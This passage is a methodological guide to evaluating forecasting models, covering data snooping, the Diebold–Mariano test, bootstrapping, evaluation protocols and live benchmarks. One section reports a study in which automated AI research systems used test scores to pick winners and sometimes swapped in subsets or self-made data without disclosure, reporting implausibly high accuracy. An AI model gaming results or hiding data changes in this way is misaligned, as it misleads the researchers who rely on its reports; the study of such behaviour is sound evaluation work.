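If the measured gains of ten models are independent and each has a standard error of 5%, the best model might beat the benchmark by 7.7%. Tested on its own, that model has a p-value of 0.06, which looks promising. The reality check gives a p-value of about 0.47, because the best of ten models that are no better than the benchmark would do at least this well nearly half the time.

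The set of models compared has to include the ones the tester discarded. Sullivan, Timmermann and White (1998), in *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, judged the best trading rule against the full set of rules it came from. If a tester tried 200 models and enters only the final ten, the p-value will be too low. Adding very poor models raises the p-value and can hide a good model. Hansen reduced this weakness in a 2005 refinement of the test. Corradi and Swanson (2011), in *The White Reality Check and Some of Its Recent Extensions*, review versions that also allow for error in the models' estimated parameters.

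The reality check also treats the test period as fixed. It corrects for trying many models on the same dates, so a tester who also tried different split dates needs a further correction.

### Research systems that select their own results

Software can now run this kind of search without a person deciding to. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which use language models to plan experiments, run them and write the paper. The systems had to classify sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, a task Luo and colleagues invented so that the language models could not have seen it in training. The systems faced the same choices of dataset, measure and result as in forecasting, although the task was not a forecasting one.

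Researchers first offered Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 20 datasets of varying difficulty, with random names and in random order, and asked each system to choose four. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly when it saw only the names. When it also saw the best previous score on each dataset, the share of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty groups rose from 18% to 47%.

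Luo and colleagues tested how two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, choose which measure to report. They defined two equally valid versions of accuracy and corrupted the test labels so that one came out lower. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mainly on which measure the instructions listed first. The AI Scientist v2 reported other measures instead of these two in 16 of 40 runs. The researchers found no evidence that either system picked measures to flatter its results. An arbitrary choice of measure is still a problem if someone later keeps only the successful papers.

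In another experiment, two AI research systems sometimes changed the data without disclosing it. The researchers had flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random, so a sound method should not score much above 80% or 70%, respectively. The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% in four of 20 runs. In five runs, it had replaced the data with a subset or with examples it had made, and its papers did not always mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of 20 runs and disclosed it in neither.

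The last experiment tested directly whether the systems select on test results. Luo and colleagues took five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects and had each system choose the best, ten times per project. They then reversed the order of the test scores, leaving the training and validation scores unchanged. Validation data are set aside for choosing between models, so that the test data can stay unused until the end. A system that ignored the test scores would therefore have made the same choices before and after the reversal.

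| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems let test scores influence the choice, and The AI Scientist v2 mostly followed them. The experiment doesn't show how much this inflates a published score, and the amount depends on the size of the test. With 10,000 independent test examples and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 0.4 percentage points, so the best of five equally good candidates would on average score only about half a point above its true accuracy. In a forecasting test with the equivalent of 50 independent windows, luck could raise the best score far more.

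The exact rates apply only to these two systems and the models they ran on. The AI Scientist v2 wrote its code with o3-mini, a model from early 2025, and newer systems may choose better. But the selection bias arises because the part of the system that picks the winner has access to the test scores, and a more capable model wouldn't change that. A faster model could try more candidates, which would increase the bias.

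Such selection is hard to detect from the finished paper alone. For each of four flaws, Luo and colleagues had another language model judge 200 projects, half of which had the flaw. Some flaws had arisen naturally and others had been planted. Given only the paper, the judge was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. With the code and the logs of every experiment, it was right 74% of the time, but it also flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one paper in ten had a flaw, only about 22% of the papers it flagged would be flawed. Logs are therefore worth demanding, but a paper flagged by this kind of judge needs a closer look before anyone concludes that it is flawed.

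### Fixing the choices or reporting every variant

The simplest safeguard is to make every choice before seeing any test result, including which datasets to use and how to combine repeated training runs, and to save the plan with a date that others can check. A tester who has to depart from the plan should report the results with and without the change.

A plan written before testing gives weaker protection on public datasets, because earlier papers have already shown which kinds of model do well on each. Someone who knows those results can write a plan that favours their model without running any tests. The tester can avoid this by using every dataset in a collection that someone else assembled, or by scoring forecasts of data that don't exist yet.

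A plan can allow the many tries that developing a model requires. The tester can compare as many versions as needed on validation data from before the test period, then score the chosen version once on the test data. In an automated system, the component that picks the version should likewise have no access to the test scores until it has chosen.

When several analyses are reasonable, researchers can report all of them instead of only the best, including any they abandoned, and mark the main one. In the example of ten windows, a reader would see results from about −8% to +8%, centred on zero, and would not mistake the best one for an improvement. Winning in 18 of 24 variants is weaker evidence than winning in 18 of 24 independent tests, because the variants share data.

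Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, similarly recommend showing the error for each window as well as the average. They point out that a large error may reflect an irregular window instead of a poor model. That can help explain a result, but dropping the irregular windows after seeing the errors would again be outcome-dependent selection.

If the tester has already picked a winner from the test results, the cleanest remedy is to score it again on new data, where its measured gain will on average equal its true gain. If new data would take too long to arrive, the tester can run a reality check on the stored losses of every candidate. When only the number of tries is known, the tester can divide the significance level by that number, so with ten tries a p-value has to be below 0.5% instead of 5%. This correction is stricter than necessary when the tries are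 correlated, and it works only if the tester has counted every try.

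## Testing whether a difference in error is real

Two models' average errors are almost never exactly equal, so one model will have the lower error even if the tester makes only one comparison and fixes every choice in advance. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (Diebold, 2012) gives the example of two US inflation forecasts, one from a survey and one from bond prices, with MSEs of 1.80 and 1.92. The survey forecast had the lower error in this sample, but that could be luck even if both sources were equally accurate in the long run. A significance test estimates how often luck alone would produce a gap at least this large.

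### Why both models need the same test points

The test starts from the loss differential, the difference between two models' losses on the same test point:

dₜ = L(rival's error) − L(model's error)

Here L is the loss, such as the squared error, and a positive dₜ favours the model. The average of dₜ equals the difference between the two average losses, so pairing the points doesn't change the measured gap. It does change the uncertainty:

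Var(d) = Var(L₁) + Var(L₂) − 2 Cov(L₁, L₂)

Two models usually have large errors on the same days, so the covariance of their losses is large. Suppose each model's losses have a standard deviation of 2 and the correlation between them is 0.92. The variance of d, the difference in loss at each point, is then 4 + 4 − 7.36 = 0.64, and its standard deviation is 0.8. With 200 independent points, the standard error of the mean difference is 0.8/√200, or 0.057. If each model had its own 200 points, the covariance would be zero and the standard error would be √(8/200), or 0.2. Each model would then need 2,500 points to match the precision of the paired test.

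For the same reason, overlapping error bars don't show that two models are equally good. In *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024) removed or replaced the language model in three forecasting methods. One method, OneFitsAll, did better with its language model on the ETTh1 dataset, but Tan and colleagues cited the substantial overlap between the separate 95% intervals as a reason for doubt. In the example above, each model's own interval would extend 0.28 either way, so the intervals would mostly overlap at a gap of 0.15, even though that gap is 2.65 times the paired standard error.

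The counts of wins are better evidence. At least one of three versions without the language model had a lower error than the original in 26 of 26 comparisons for Time-LLM and 22 of 26 for CALF. For OneFitsAll it was 19 of 26, which is about what you would expect by chance if all four versions were equally good.

Kavoosighafi, Eidenskog and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Benchmark of Deep Time-Series Models for Smart Meter Energy Forecasting*, made a similar comparison for a group of seven London households. The best and worst of nine neural networks had MSEs of 0.134 and 0.192, a gap smaller than the standard error of any single model's average. That standard error includes the differences between households, which affect every model, so they should have used the standard error of the household-by-household differences in error between the two models. With seven households, their caution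 about the gap is probably justified anyway.

### The Diebold–Mariano test step by step

Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, introduced the standard test. It works with many kinds of loss and allows a forecast's errors to be correlated over time and with the other forecast's errors. For n test points at a horizon of h steps, with a new origin at every step, the calculation is:

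1. Calculate dₜ at every point and take the average, d̄.
2. Calculate the autocovariances, which measure how strongly differentials k steps apart move together: γₖ = (1/n) Σ (dₜ − d̄)(dₜ₋ₖ − d̄). For k = 0 this is the ordinary variance.
3. Add them up to get the long-run variance: ω² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γₕ₋₁).
4. Divide the average by its standard error: DM = d̄ / √(ω²/n).
5. If the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

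The sum in step 3 stops at h − 1 because the errors of optimal h-step forecasts are uncorrelated when the forecasts are made h or more steps apart. For example, two six-month forecasts made one month apart have correlated errors because they share five months of unforeseen events, while two made six months apart share none.

In small samples the test finds too many significant differences. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, therefore multiply the statistic by

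√((n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n)

and compare it with the t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which has a stricter threshold than 1.96. For 200 one-step forecasts the factor is 0.997, so the correction hardly matters. For 16 forecasts six steps ahead it is 0.66 and the threshold rises to 2.13, so an uncorrected statistic of 3 is no longer significant.

The correction can't help when the variance estimate is negative, which can happen because the autocovariances in step 3 may be negative. In *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) simulated forecasts six steps ahead and got a negative estimate about 20% of the time with 16 forecasts and over 40% with eight. Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative estimate as zero, but this automatically makes the difference significant. A safer option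 is to multiply each γₖ by a weight that falls steadily with k (the Bartlett kernel), which keeps the estimate from going negative.

### A worked example

Suppose the average differential is 0.15, its standard deviation is 0.8 and there are 200 points. If the points are independent, the standard error is 0.0566 and the statistic is 0.15/0.0566 = 2.65. Luck would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time.

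Now suppose that neighbouring differentials have a correlation of 0.5, which halves with each further step. By the formula for the effective sample size, the variance of the average triples, because (1 + 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 3. The standard error rises to 0.098 and the statistic falls to 1.53, with a p-value of about 0.13, so the same measured gain is no longer significant.

The result depends on how many autocovariances the tester includes:

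| Autocovariances included | Variance relative to independence | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 2.65 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.88 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 1.60 |
| All | 3.00 | 1.53 |

For one-step forecasts, the h − 1 rule includes none of them and gives 2.65. The rule assumes the forecasts are close to optimal, which the tester can't take for granted. Harvey and colleagues also note that the test needs more lags when large errors cluster in time, as they do in financial data. Testers should therefore check the autocorrelations of dₜ before choosing the number of lags.

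### Series on which the test fails

Diebold's main condition is that the loss differential has a constant mean, variance and autocovariances throughout the test period. He recommends plotting the differential to check.

*Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2025) shows that as autocorrelation grows very strong, the test first becomes less able to detect real differences in accuracy and then, past a certain point, indicates differences that don't exist. Simple benchmarks make these problems worse. A constant forecast of 2% for euro-area inflation is wrong in the same direction for long stretches, so its losses are strongly autocorrelated. The test can therefore be less able to distinguish a good forecast from a poor benchmark than from a competitor that is nearly as good.

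The test can also miss differences when the models' relative accuracy changes over time. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show that shifts in the mean differential inflate the variance estimate, which can hide a real average difference. If one model leads in the first half and the other in the second, the differences may average to zero, and the test can't detect them. Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026), in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*, instead average the differential over short moving windows and test the largest of these averages. They found that professional forecasters surveyed in the United States beat simple statistical methods mainly during recessions.

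A test of whether one component of a model helps can be unreliable when the component is useless. The forecasts with and without it may then be nearly identical, so the average difference in error and its standard error both approach zero, and their ratio need not follow the usual distribution. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, address this by adding a random perturbation to both the numerator and the denominator.

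### The block bootstrap and the choice of what to resample

The block bootstrap estimates uncertainty by building artificial test periods from random blocks of dates, as White's reality check does. The tester calculates the difference in error between the models on each of several thousand such periods, and the middle 95% of these differences forms an interval. If the interval excludes zero, the difference is significant at about the 5% level. The method also works for results with no simple variance formula, such as a skill score or a geometric mean of error ratios.

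Blocks have to be long enough to preserve the correlation between neighbouring points. In the worked example, the true variance is three times what it would be if the points were independent. Blocks of five points would give an estimate of about 2.2 times, and blocks of 20 about 2.8 times. But 200 points contain only ten separate blocks of 20, so the estimate becomes noisy. Coroneo and Iacone caution that bootstrapping is reliable only when the dependence isn't too strong for the length of the sample.

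The tester also has to decide what to resample, and the interval covers only that source of variation:

| Resampled | Question the interval answers | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks of time | Would the gap persist in another period like this one? | The series |
| Series | Would it persist for other products or customers of this kind? | The dates |
| Whole datasets | Would it persist on other datasets like those in the benchmark? | The data within each dataset |

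When resampling time, the tester should draw the same dates for every series, because a holiday or a heatwave affects many series at once. When resampling a benchmark, the tester should draw whole datasets rather than individual test configurations, because several configurations often come from the same data.

### Comparing many methods at once

With 25 methods there are 300 possible pairs, so testers often begin with a single test of all of them. The Friedman test ranks the methods within each block of data, such as one customer at one origin, and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. It doesn't identify which methods differ. The Nemenyi test does this by calculating a *critical difference*, the smallest gap in average rank that counts as significant:

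CD = q √(k(k + 1) / (6N))

where k is the number of methods, N is the number of blocks and q comes from a statistical table. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that the result depends on which methods are included, because adding poor ones can widen the critical difference and hide a real gap between the others.

Islam and Mohammed used both tests in their marketplace study. With 25 methods and 10,341 blocks, the critical difference was 0.37. But the tests assume independent blocks, and each customer contributed up to eight blocks. Keeping one randomly chosen origin per customer widened the critical difference to 0.92 but barely changed the order of the methods.

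IMAPA, a method for irregular demand, had the best average rank, 10.33. With a threshold of 0.37, four other methods are statistically tied with it. With the wider threshold of 0.92, six are tied with it, including a simple weighted average of the last three months, which has an average rank of 10.76. Even 0.92 may be too narrow, because customers scored at the same forecast origin still share the same months and market shocks.

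### What 126 and 66,068 errors can show

Islam and Mohammed also used Diebold–Mariano tests to compare other methods with the company's existing one, whose rank reversed between the market total and individual customers. They found no method significantly better than the existing one on the market total, where they pooled 126 errors, but found 19 that were significantly better on individual customers, where they pooled 66,068. They conclude that the number of pooled errors determines the test's result.

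Pooling has a large effect on what a test can detect. If the errors were independent and equally variable, the larger test could detect a gap 23 times smaller than the smaller test could. But pooling can't explain the whole contrast, because the two tests score different forecasts. Only one method ranked ahead of the company's on the total, so more data on the total would have been very unlikely to show 19 methods to be better.

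Their check for dependence is also evidence against sample size as the main explanation. A shock in one month affects thousands of customers, and the small-sample correction accounts only for correlation over time, so they averaged the error differences across customers within each month and repeated the test on the 25 monthly averages. All 19 methods remained significantly better, which suggests their gains were consistent enough from month to month to be detected with only 25 values.

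The loss used in the significance test also has to match the one used to rank the methods. LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, had a lower average root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE) than the company's method (0.908 against 1.090), but it was significantly worse in the Diebold–Mariano test on absolute errors.

### Real but undetected, significant but trivial

A small test can easily miss a real difference. If the model's true advantage in the worked example with autocorrelation were 0.15, a test on 200 points would detect it only about a third of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 670 points.

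A result that isn't significant doesn't show that two models are equal. Sitaula and Opitz also compared the naive forecast with two ensembles of neural networks in their S&P 500 test. The naive forecast did better than both, but neither lead was significant (test statistics of 1.35 and 1.15). They rightly attribute this to the test's limited power and don't claim that the networks matched the naive forecast. For the first ensemble, the 95% confidence interval runs from a lead for the naive forecast about 2.5 times the measured one to a small lead for the networks.

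With enough data, even a difference too small to matter in practice can be statistically significant. If the worked example had 20,000 points, a differential of 0.02 would be significant. With an average loss of 3, that is an improvement of 0.7%, which may not justify switching models.

Kavoosighafi and colleagues found this in practice. Their Friedman tests all gave p-values below 0.001, partly because they used a large number of overlapping windows. They then estimated how often one model's error would exceed another's on a randomly chosen window. On the London data, the figure stayed between 46.7% and 53.3% for every pair of networks in all 15 configurations, where 50% means no difference. (In its standard form, this measure doesn't pair the windows, so variation in their difficulty pulls it towards 50%.)

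Islam and Mohammed recommend reporting gaps in average rank because they say the critical difference doesn't inflate with the number of series. This conflicts with the formula, in which the critical difference shrinks as N grows, and with their own check, in which it widened when they used fewer blocks. Hewamalage and colleagues accept that tiny differences become significant in large tests and see this as a sign of reliable results. They are right if the blocks are independent, but a reliable difference can still be too small to matter.

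The tester should therefore report the size of the gain with an interval. If the average loss is 3, the gain in the worked example is 5%, with a 95% interval from 1% worse to 11% better. A reader can compare these figures with the smallest gain worth having, but can't do that with a p-value of 0.13 alone.

### Variation across training runs

Diebold stresses that his test compares forecasts, not the models that produced them. This matters for neural networks because their training starts from random numbers, so changing the seed changes the forecasts. *Entropy Guided Dynamic Patch Segmentation for Time Series Transformers* (2025) reports that MSEs from five seeds had a standard deviation of 0.013 on ETTh1 at a horizon of 720 hours, but at most 0.001 on weather data. If two networks' MSEs each have a standard deviation of 0.013 and each network is trained once, the difference between their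 MSEs has a standard deviation of 0.018 from the seeds alone.

Repeating the training reduces this uncertainty but leaves the uncertainty from the test data. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) separates the two for software agents trained from 30 seeds and tested on many maps. For forecasts that don't change when the same trained model runs again, with test windows in place of maps, its formula becomes

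Var(average) = σ²(seed)/S + σ²(window)/W + σ²(seed × window)/(S × W)

where S is the number of seeds and W the number of independent windows. The last term covers windows that are harder for some seeds than for others. Suppose that in the worked example the seeds add a standard deviation of 0.1 to the gap, and ignore the last term. The standard error is 0.14 with one seed and 0.11 with five. No number of seeds can bring it below 0.098, because that part comes from the 200 test points.

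*Lift Out, Kick In* (2026) reports both kinds of evidence for Loki, a network that models the effects of events such as holidays. It compares Loki with the strongest competitor on each dataset, averaging the losses over seeds and then by forecast origin before running the Diebold–Mariano test:

| Dataset | Reduction in MAE | Seeds on which Loki won | Forecast origins | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
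| Ride-hailing | 3.0% | 5 of 5 | 178 | 0.010 |
| Beijing taxis | 5.3% | 4 of 5 | 20 | 0.20 |
| M5 retail sales | 6.0% | 5 of 5 | 1 | no test possible |
| Rossmann stores | 11.7% | 5 of 5 | 162 | below 0.001 |
| Seoul bicycles | 2.2% | 3 of 5 | 73 | 0.85 |

On M5, Loki had lower error with every seed, but all five runs forecast the same dates from the same origin. The 3.0% gain on ride-hailing has better support than the 6.0% gain on M5, because it comes from 178 origins.

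An interval computed by resampling the test data doesn't show how much the error would vary if the model were retrained. *TinyCast* (2026) states that its bootstrap resamples test configurations, not training runs, and reports the spread over three seeds separately. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) also treats the two separately. Very close results need both checks. In the marketplace study, the top two neural networks had average RMSSEs of 0.806 and 0.809, and repeating the whole experiment changed one network's score in the third decimal place, so their order could be due to the seeds.

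### What a significance test cannot repair

A significance test does not account for how the test points were chosen. Suppose two models are equally accurate and the differential is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.8. A tester who deletes the roughly 100 of 200 points on which the favoured model lost will get a test statistic of about 13. An ordinary p-value is also misleading for a winner picked from many tries, because it assumes a single comparison chosen in advance.

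An unrepresentative test period causes a similar mistake, even when nothing is deleted. The standard error measures how much the result would vary across periods like the one tested. If professional forecasters outperform a model mainly in recessions, a test on ten years of steady growth could find no difference, however many forecasts it included.

The test also can't show whether the reference was worth beating. In the earlier example of a series with a correlation of 0.2 between successive values, always predicting the long-run mean had an RMSE 21% below that of repeating the last value. If the values are normally distributed, 250 test days would typically give a statistic above 4 in favour of this constant prediction.

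## Writing an evaluation protocol and checking someone else's

No significance test can make up for a poor choice of dates, test points or reference, so authors have to choose these carefully before testing and record them in enough detail for others to check. If a paper leaves out part of this record, a reviewer can often reconstruct it.

### The author's protocol

The table lists ten decisions in the order an author has to make them. In the invented example, a utility wants day-ahead forecasts of demand at 40 substations.

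| Decision | Example of the record |
|---|---|
| 1. Targets and level | Hourly demand in megawatts at each of 40 substations, 1 to 24 hours ahead. No score for the total, which nobody uses. |
| 2. Test period | 52 whole weeks, from Monday 6 January 2025 to Sunday 4 January 2026. One heatwave, no major outage. |
| 3. Origins and retraining | Midnight every day, which gives 364 disjoint windows. Retraining on the first of each month, as in real use. |
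| 4. List of points | All 364 × 24 × 40 = 349,440 points, in a public file with the substation, origin and target hour. |
| 5. Missing values and failed runs | No model gets a score for hours in the meter-fault log. The reference forecast replaces any failed run. The paper gives the number of each. |
| 6. Error measure | RMSE, because large misses cost disproportionately more. Every model minimises squared error in training. |
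| 7. Reference | The same hour one week earlier, the best of five simple forecasts on 2024 data. |
| 8. Averaging | Geometric mean of the 40 RMSE ratios to the reference, with equal weights. |
| 9. Uncertainty | 95% interval from resampling two-week blocks of dates, with the same dates for every substation. Smallest gain worth having: 3%. |
| 10. Choices fixed in advance | Decisions 1 to 9 and the analysis code, published before the first test forecast. A dated log of later changes. |

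Authors often skip the fifth decision because it looks like routine data cleaning, but it can change the score. In the TIME benchmark, Qiao and colleagues replace extreme outliers with the previous valid observation, so a one-step naive forecast is always right at those points. They also flag for removal any series that looks like pure noise, on which no model could have shown any skill. Both rules are defensible, but readers need to know how many values and series they affect.

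Ait Yahia and colleagues end their audit of forecasting code with a checklist of six requests to authors:

- count a model's parameters from the released code;
- give all models the same length of history, and also report each model's best length;
- score every test window;
- report computing costs as well as model size;
- include the seasonal naive forecast;
- say whether the model knows where in the daily or weekly cycle a window starts.

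The protocol should also state how much history each model gets. On road traffic data, the average MSE of CycleNet, a small forecasting model, fell from 0.486 with 96 hours of history to 0.406 with 720. An author who gives only the new model the longer history could mistake the gain from extra history for a better design. The checklist doesn't include test dates, the number of origins or an interval, so a paper could satisfy all six items with a test too small to rank the models.

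### What a dated plan can prove

Nicolaysen (2026) followed a plan of this kind in *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines*, which compared three foundation models with two simpler models at forecasting the carbon intensity of electricity in nine Nordic zones, up to 96 hours ahead. Before running the foundation models, Nicolaysen fixed and timestamped the design, the analysis code and the *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest true difference the test could reliably detect. Any smaller measured difference would count as "not determined", neither a win nor a tie.

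On 361 daily origins in 2025, the foundation models' MAPE was 0.95 to 1.35 percentage points below that of both simpler models. The minimum detectable effect was 0.41 points, so the test was large enough to detect these gains. But the 2025 data might have been in the foundation models' training data. Nicolaysen therefore ran a second test on 14 origins that fell after the release of all three foundation models. Their MAPE was again lower, by 0.73 to 1.33 points, but the minimum detectable effect was 2.99 points, so the result was "not determined". Without the rule, an author could easily have presented the second test as confirmation.

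The plan set a minimum detectable effect only for the MAPE. For forecasts of the whole range of possible values, Nicolaysen reports p-values below 0.0001 from the same 14 origins. Those p-values are probably too low, because the 96-hour windows overlap and only four non-overlapping ones would fit in the period.

A public timestamp proves that a plan existed by a certain time, but not that the author hadn't already run the forecasts. Readers have to trust Nicolaysen about the order of events, especially since the outcomes of the second test were already known. Forecasts timestamped before the outcomes occur are stronger evidence, and Nicolaysen has started a daily log of them.

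Nicolaysen also numbered and dated every departure from the original method. In one zone, the fitting procedure for a simpler model stopped after one step instead of the 22 it had taken in an earlier run, and Nicolaysen couldn't find the cause. The model's MAPE changed only from 2.466% to 2.460%. Nicolaysen reported the discrepancy and left the fit alone, which was better than adjusting the model until it gave the expected result.

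### *fev-bench* as a working protocol

Authors who want to compare general-purpose models can use a ready-made protocol. *fev-bench*, by Shchur and colleagues, has 100 tasks in seven domains, such as energy, retail and health. Each task fixes the data, the horizon and the forecast origins. The scoring works as follows:

1. A task with fewer than ten series gets up to 20 test windows, one with 10 to 2,000 series gets up to 10, and a larger one gets a single window.
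2. For each task, the benchmark averages the model's MASE over the windows. It also has a second measure for forecasts of a range of values.
3. If a model crashes or runs out of time on a task, it gets the seasonal naive forecast's error.
4. The skill score is one minus the geometric mean of the model's error ratios to the seasonal naive.
5. The win rate is the chance that the model has a lower error than a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task. A tie counts as half a win.
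6. To compare two models, the benchmark bootstraps a 95% interval for each score from 1,000 resamples of the tasks, keeping the two models' results on a task together.

Chronos-2 leads on MASE, with a skill score of 35.5% and a win rate of 87.2%. TiRex has a slightly higher win rate than TimesFM-2.5 (77.0% against 76.1%) but a slightly lower skill score (30.0% against 30.2%). The published intervals, which use the second measure, show Chronos-2 clearly ahead but no clear order between the other two.

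These intervals describe how the result might change with a different set of tasks, not with different dates. The daily M5 task has 30,490 series but only one window, so every series is tested on the same 28 days. One storm or holiday could affect the whole result. Ten windows on a random tenth of the series would require the same number of forecasts and cover ten times as many dates.

The intervals are probably also too narrow, because some tasks share a data source. Four tasks use data from the same two electricity transformers at different time steps, and six use data from the supermarket chain Favorita.

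The rule for failed runs limits how much a failure can hurt a model's score, so a model whose error would have been three times that of the seasonal naive forecast scores better if it crashes. Shchur and colleagues publish the number of failures next to the scores, so readers can see whether this matters. It makes little difference among the leading models.

Training overlap is harder to check. Developers must report whether their pretrained model trained on any part of a task's dataset. If it did, the benchmark replaces the model's result on that task with that of an older model, Chronos-Bolt. This keeps all models on the same 100 tasks and discourages training on them. But 28 of Moirai-2.0's 100 results are Chronos-Bolt's, which brings the two models' scores closer together. When Shchur and colleagues left out Moirai-2.0 and dropped the ten tasks with reported overlap for any other model,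 the order of the remaining models didn't change.

The rule works only if developers know what their training data contain. Meyer and colleagues traced 401 datasets through the papers on 22 foundation models and found that only 6% had never been used to train any of the models. People also rename datasets when they copy them, and one set of electricity records circulates under three names. In documented cases, leaks improved test scores by more than 50%. The *fev-bench* rule also ignores training on the same data at another time step, so a model trained on hourly readings can still count as untrained on the daily averages.

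### Hidden tests and forecasts lodged in advance

Organisers can prevent some of these leaks by keeping the test data secret, as many forecasting competitions do, or by collecting forecasts before the outcomes exist.

| Problem | Hidden test data | Forecasts lodged before the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the test values | Prevented while the data stay secret | Prevented |
| Learning about the test period from related series | Possible if the period is in the past | Prevented |
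| Choosing a model by its test score | Limited by a cap on submissions | Possible by entering many models and publicising the best |
| A short or unusual test period | Possible | Possible |
| A weak reference or unsuitable error measure | Possible | Possible |

Shchur and colleagues object that hidden and live tests don't suit day-to-day model development. Hidden tests don't show developers which series their model got wrong, and with live tests developers have to wait for the outcomes. They can work on public data instead and save the hidden or live test for checking the final claim.

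Both methods also test a model only on events that occur in the test period. Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026), in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*, give the example of the February 2021 winter storm in Texas, when models with low errors in earlier tests faced record heating demand, frozen power plants and failing sensors all at once. Zhao and colleagues propose altering test data to imitate such events, stating the size and duration of each, and reporting the error for each scenario.

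They argue that this also protects against leaks, because a model can't have seen the altered data in training. The protection is only partial, because in some of their proposed tests only the input changes, so a model that had memorised the target could still benefit. The results also depend on how realistic the invented event is. Stress tests are therefore a useful addition to a test on real outcomes but can't replace it.

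### Live benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

*TS-Arena* (2025) describes a platform for forecasting 186 energy series. Forecasters receive the latest data and must submit before the next observation arrives, 15 minutes or an hour later. The platform scores each forecast by MASE and turns the results into Elo ratings, which come from wins and losses as in chess.

The published results, however, come from stored 2025 data, which the organisers used to start the leaderboard, rather than from live forecasts. They ran each model only on dates after its release. Chronos-2 had the highest rating, 1,289, followed by TiRex with 1,270, while the seasonal naive had 922. This is useful support for Chronos-2's lead on *fev-bench*, which several of Chronos-2's developers built.

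TiRex had the lowest average MASE, 0.682 against 0.732 for Chronos-2, but these averages cover different dates because TiRex took part from the end of May and Chronos-2 only from October. The Elo ratings avoid this problem because they compare two models only on rounds that both entered. The intervals around those ratings come from replaying the same rounds in random order, so they measure how much the order affects the ratings, not how much the ratings would vary over another year.

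In *Impermanent*, Garza, Rosillo and colleagues (2026) forecast activity on 400 popular GitHub projects. Their rules require every model to forecast before the outcome is known. In the results up to 12 February 2026, TimesFM-2.5 led on three of four summary measures, and foundation models took the top four places. But the schedule allows only about four or five forecast origins at each time step by that date. The first monthly origin, 1 October 2025, was also before the release of Chronos-2, one of the models tested, so its forecast from that origin was probably run later.

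*LiveHouse-TS* scores a model only on data released after the model joined, and its rankings changed from week to week. Wen and colleagues collect 17 datasets but report results for only ten because the other seven had gaps. Among 12 methods, TimesFM-2.5 had the best average rank by RMSE but one of the worst by CRPS, an error measure for forecasts that give a range of possible values. On *Impermanent*, TimesFM-2.5 had the best rank by CRPS.

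The two benchmarks use different data, so both results could be right. But *LiveHouse-TS* scores any forecast that is only a single number as if it were completely certain. If TimesFM's ranges had failed to reach the scoring code, the result would look much like the one reported. The organisers could check this by inspecting the stored forecasts.

Developers can also report live results selectively. The FutureX leaderboard has new questions about future events every week. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) reports that one system ranked fourth, second, first and sixth in four consecutive rounds. Its developers published all four ranks, but they could truthfully have announced only the first place.

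### Auditing a paper step by step

Suppose a paper presents a neural network that forecasts a region's hourly electricity demand 24 hours ahead. The paper reports an RMSE of 210 megawatts (MW) on 100 test points from 2025, with no baseline. The paper, the region and all the figures in this audit are invented.

1. **Count the eligible points.** The year has 8,760 hours, and the model could have forecast all of them. The authors scored 1.1%.

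2. **Find the dates.** If the paper doesn't give them, the reviewer can match the actual values in its plots or data files to the public record. The 100 points turn out to be consecutive hours, from midnight at the start of Monday 12 May to 4 a.m. on Friday. They include no weekend, holiday or extreme weather.

3. **Compute the naive error from public data.** On 2024 data, repeating the same hour of the previous week works better than repeating the previous day, so the reviewer uses the weekly copy as the reference. Its RMSE is 250 MW on the 100 hours and 479 MW over the full year. The authors' test hours were therefore much easier than average.

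4. **Convert the result to a skill score.** On the 100 hours, the skill score is 1 − 210/250, or 16%. If the authors haven't released their code, the reviewer has to stop here. The full-year RMSE would be about 402 MW if the model kept the same skill all year, but four days are little evidence that it would.

5. **Rerun the model on the full period.** The reviewer first checks that the code reproduces the 210 MW on the original hours, so that any later difference comes from the test points and not from a faulty installation. The full run then gives an RMSE of 440 MW. Compared with 479 MW for the weekly copy, that looks like a skill of 8%.

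6. **Look at the test loader.** The run scored only 8,192 hours, which is exactly two batches of 4,096. The code had dropped the incomplete last batch of 568 hours, from the morning of 8 December to the end of the year. On the hours that remained, the weekly copy's RMSE is 460 MW, so the model's skill is 4%, not 8%. On the dropped hours, which include Christmas, the model's RMSE is 900 MW and the copy's is 700 MW. The model's RMSE over the full year is

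√((8,192 × 440² + 568 × 900²) / 8,760) = 483 MW

which is 1% worse than the weekly copy.

| After step | What the reviewer can now say |
|---|---|
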